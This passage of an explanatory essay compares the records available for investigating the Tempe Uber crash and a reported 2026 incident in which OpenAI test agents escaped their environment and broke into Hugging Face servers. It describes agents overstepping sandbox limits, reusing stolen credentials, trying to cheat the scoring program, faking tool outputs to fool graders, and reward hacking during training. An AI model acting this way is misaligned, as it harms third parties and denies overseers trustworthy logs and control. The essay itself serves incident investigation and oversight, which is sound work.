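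Systems that label objects on the road usually contain trained networks. The labels for Herzberg may have changed because the training data had too few people pushing bicycles, or because the laser points on her and her bicycle formed a different shape as she moved. An engineer with the raw sensor data and the same software version could test the second explanation by removing the points on the bicycle and running the labelling program again. If the label then stayed constant as she moved, the bicycle probably contributed to the changes.

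Uber could repair the path prediction without answering this question. But keeping an object's earlier positions only makes a changing label less harmful. The weakness in labelling could still cause a different failure, for example if the system labels a person as an object that it predicts will stay still.

For this part of the record, the investigators also depended on Uber, which supplied the data and a playback of the events. Volvo's factory-fitted modules had stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, which the NTSB used to check the car's movements, but they held no second record of the labels.

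### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour.

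*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI connected the attack to its agents by comparing records with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

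The outside researchers had far more material than the NTSB, but it had gaps.

| Record | What it contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| Transcripts | Actions, results and written reasoning from about 1,300 runs | Some activity from before computers reset, and the exact time of each action |
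| Interviews | Impressions of nine OpenAI researchers | – |
| The main model | – | Any chance to question or rerun it, because OpenAI had deactivated it |

Wijk and colleagues received the transcripts in stages, and had about 285 after their second visit to OpenAI. OpenAI took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and could trace only 25% of them to agents in those transcripts. It then supplied many more transcripts. With the larger set, an AI program found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and the likely author of another six. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Checks like this are useful in any large investigation, because investigators can't tell from the transcripts they have whether others are missing.

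The researchers could not read all 1,300 transcripts in their six days at OpenAI, since many contained millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and read many messages and passages themselves, usually ones that Sol had picked out.

Sol had drawbacks as an assistant. It had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data in one draft figure, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying, but say they might have missed it. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

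### Working out what the agents wanted

The investigators disagreed about the agents' motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July, based on Hugging Face's own analysis, that the agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI also writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, however, believe the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked.

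Their evidence includes the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol listed every reason each agent gave in its reasoning.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever came up | 44 |
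| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scoring program, and about 30% in solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these judgements in detail, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate. Most agents in the table showed an interest in both, which suggests that the investigations disagree mainly about emphasis.

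The right fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. Hiding the solutions better might work if they were looking for solutions, but it would help less if they were trying to deceive the scoring program.

The agents' reasoning also revealed a mistaken belief. They had found a way to work out the answers the scoring program expected, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and thought the program would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained those answers. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without attacking anyone. A person can read this step in the agents' decision and judge it wrong, but Hugging Face's server logs would hardly have revealed it.

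Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision, so the counts in the table show only which reasons the agents wrote down. Evidence that doesn't depend on their written reasoning also supports the view that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in its tests. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

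### Records that the agents had altered

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed more careful ones.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts, unless OpenAI meant different logs or a different kind of tampering.

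In the "SPOOFTEST" case, the transcript accurately recorded the text the agent received, but that text misrepresented what had happened on the computer. So a complete trace of an agent's inputs can still mislead investigators about what the agent did. They need a second record that the agent can't alter, such as one made by a separate computer. In Tempe, Volvo's modules provided a second record of the car's speed, though nobody suspected tampering.

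### Tracing the behaviour to training

The outside investigation did not cover how the agents had learned to behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months.

OpenAI did its own review of reasoning and actions from millions of runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed their computer systems in unintended ways increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the main model.

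This makes training a plausible cause, but the increase alone does not show that the rewards caused it. OpenAI could test this by repeating part of the training without rewarding such behaviour.

### Warnings that came before the attack

OpenAI had records of similar behaviour before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

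Uber similarly neglected its recordings of its operators. Both companies might have prevented their failures by making better use of the records they already had. A more detailed trace would have made little difference if nobody acted on it.

OpenAI also set the dates the outside researchers could study, could remove non-public information from their report, and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. A reader commenting on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called for "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. The NTSB also needed Uber's help to obtain and replay the data, but it can demand evidence by law and publish its findings without a company's permission.

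### What recorders would have captured

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots in their 2017 paper *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

In Tempe, such a recorder could have supplied the NTSB's timeline if the "relevant" information had included labels, predicted paths and braking decisions. It would also have had to store the labels' scores to help explain why the labels changed. In the attack on Hugging Face, investigators also had to know which agent wrote each message and which agents read it, so one recorder per agent would not have been enough. The recorders would also have had to be kept where the agents could not access them.

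The event data recorders in ordinary cars store less, such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. In December 2024, the US road safety agency decided to extend the period these recorders must cover before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds. The longer period would include the first detection of Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact, which the old one would have missed. However, the recorders don't have to store how a driving system labels the objects around the car.

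UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep to their lane automatically, requires an additional recorder. It records when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, is overridden by the driver or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether a person or the system was driving. In Tempe, they could have confirmed that Uber's system was in control until just before the impact, but they would not have revealed the fault in path prediction. The timestamps are accurate only to about a second, while some of the labels in Tempe lasted a few tenths of a second.

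### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Companies generally have to keep them for at least six months.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

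Article 12 would probably not have applied to either case, even if both had happened in the EU after those dates. The Act leaves detailed requirements for cars to the laws on vehicle approval. It also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

For the systems it does cover, Article 12 specifies the purpose of the logs but mostly not their contents. It lists required contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. The list does not include the scores of other possible matches.

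### Which failures investigators can explain

A case report can establish that a particular chain of events happened and that certain records were enough to reconstruct it. It can't show how common such failures are, partly because investigators are more likely to explain failures that left good records.

Suppose a warehouse company has 100 failed deliveries. Rules in the planner caused 50 of them and left clear entries in the log, while trained networks caused the other 50 by misreading labels. If investigators can explain 40 of the planner failures and 5 of the network failures, the planner's rules account for 89% of the explained failures but only half of all failures. If the company relied on these explanations, it would spend too much time on the planner.

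The Tempe investigation may show the same bias within a single case. Investigators could explain what was wrong with the rules for predicting paths and braking, which were easy to describe. They did not explain why the labels changed, although those changes set off the fault in path prediction.

Records of successful runs would help investigators judge which events in a failed run matter. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. If labels had often changed on those trips without any danger, the changes alone would be a poor warning sign, and engineers could look for what made this case different. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board or taken part in the attack. The transcripts could show what those agents wrote before they joined,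 but not how often other agents had the same thoughts and carried on with their own tasks.
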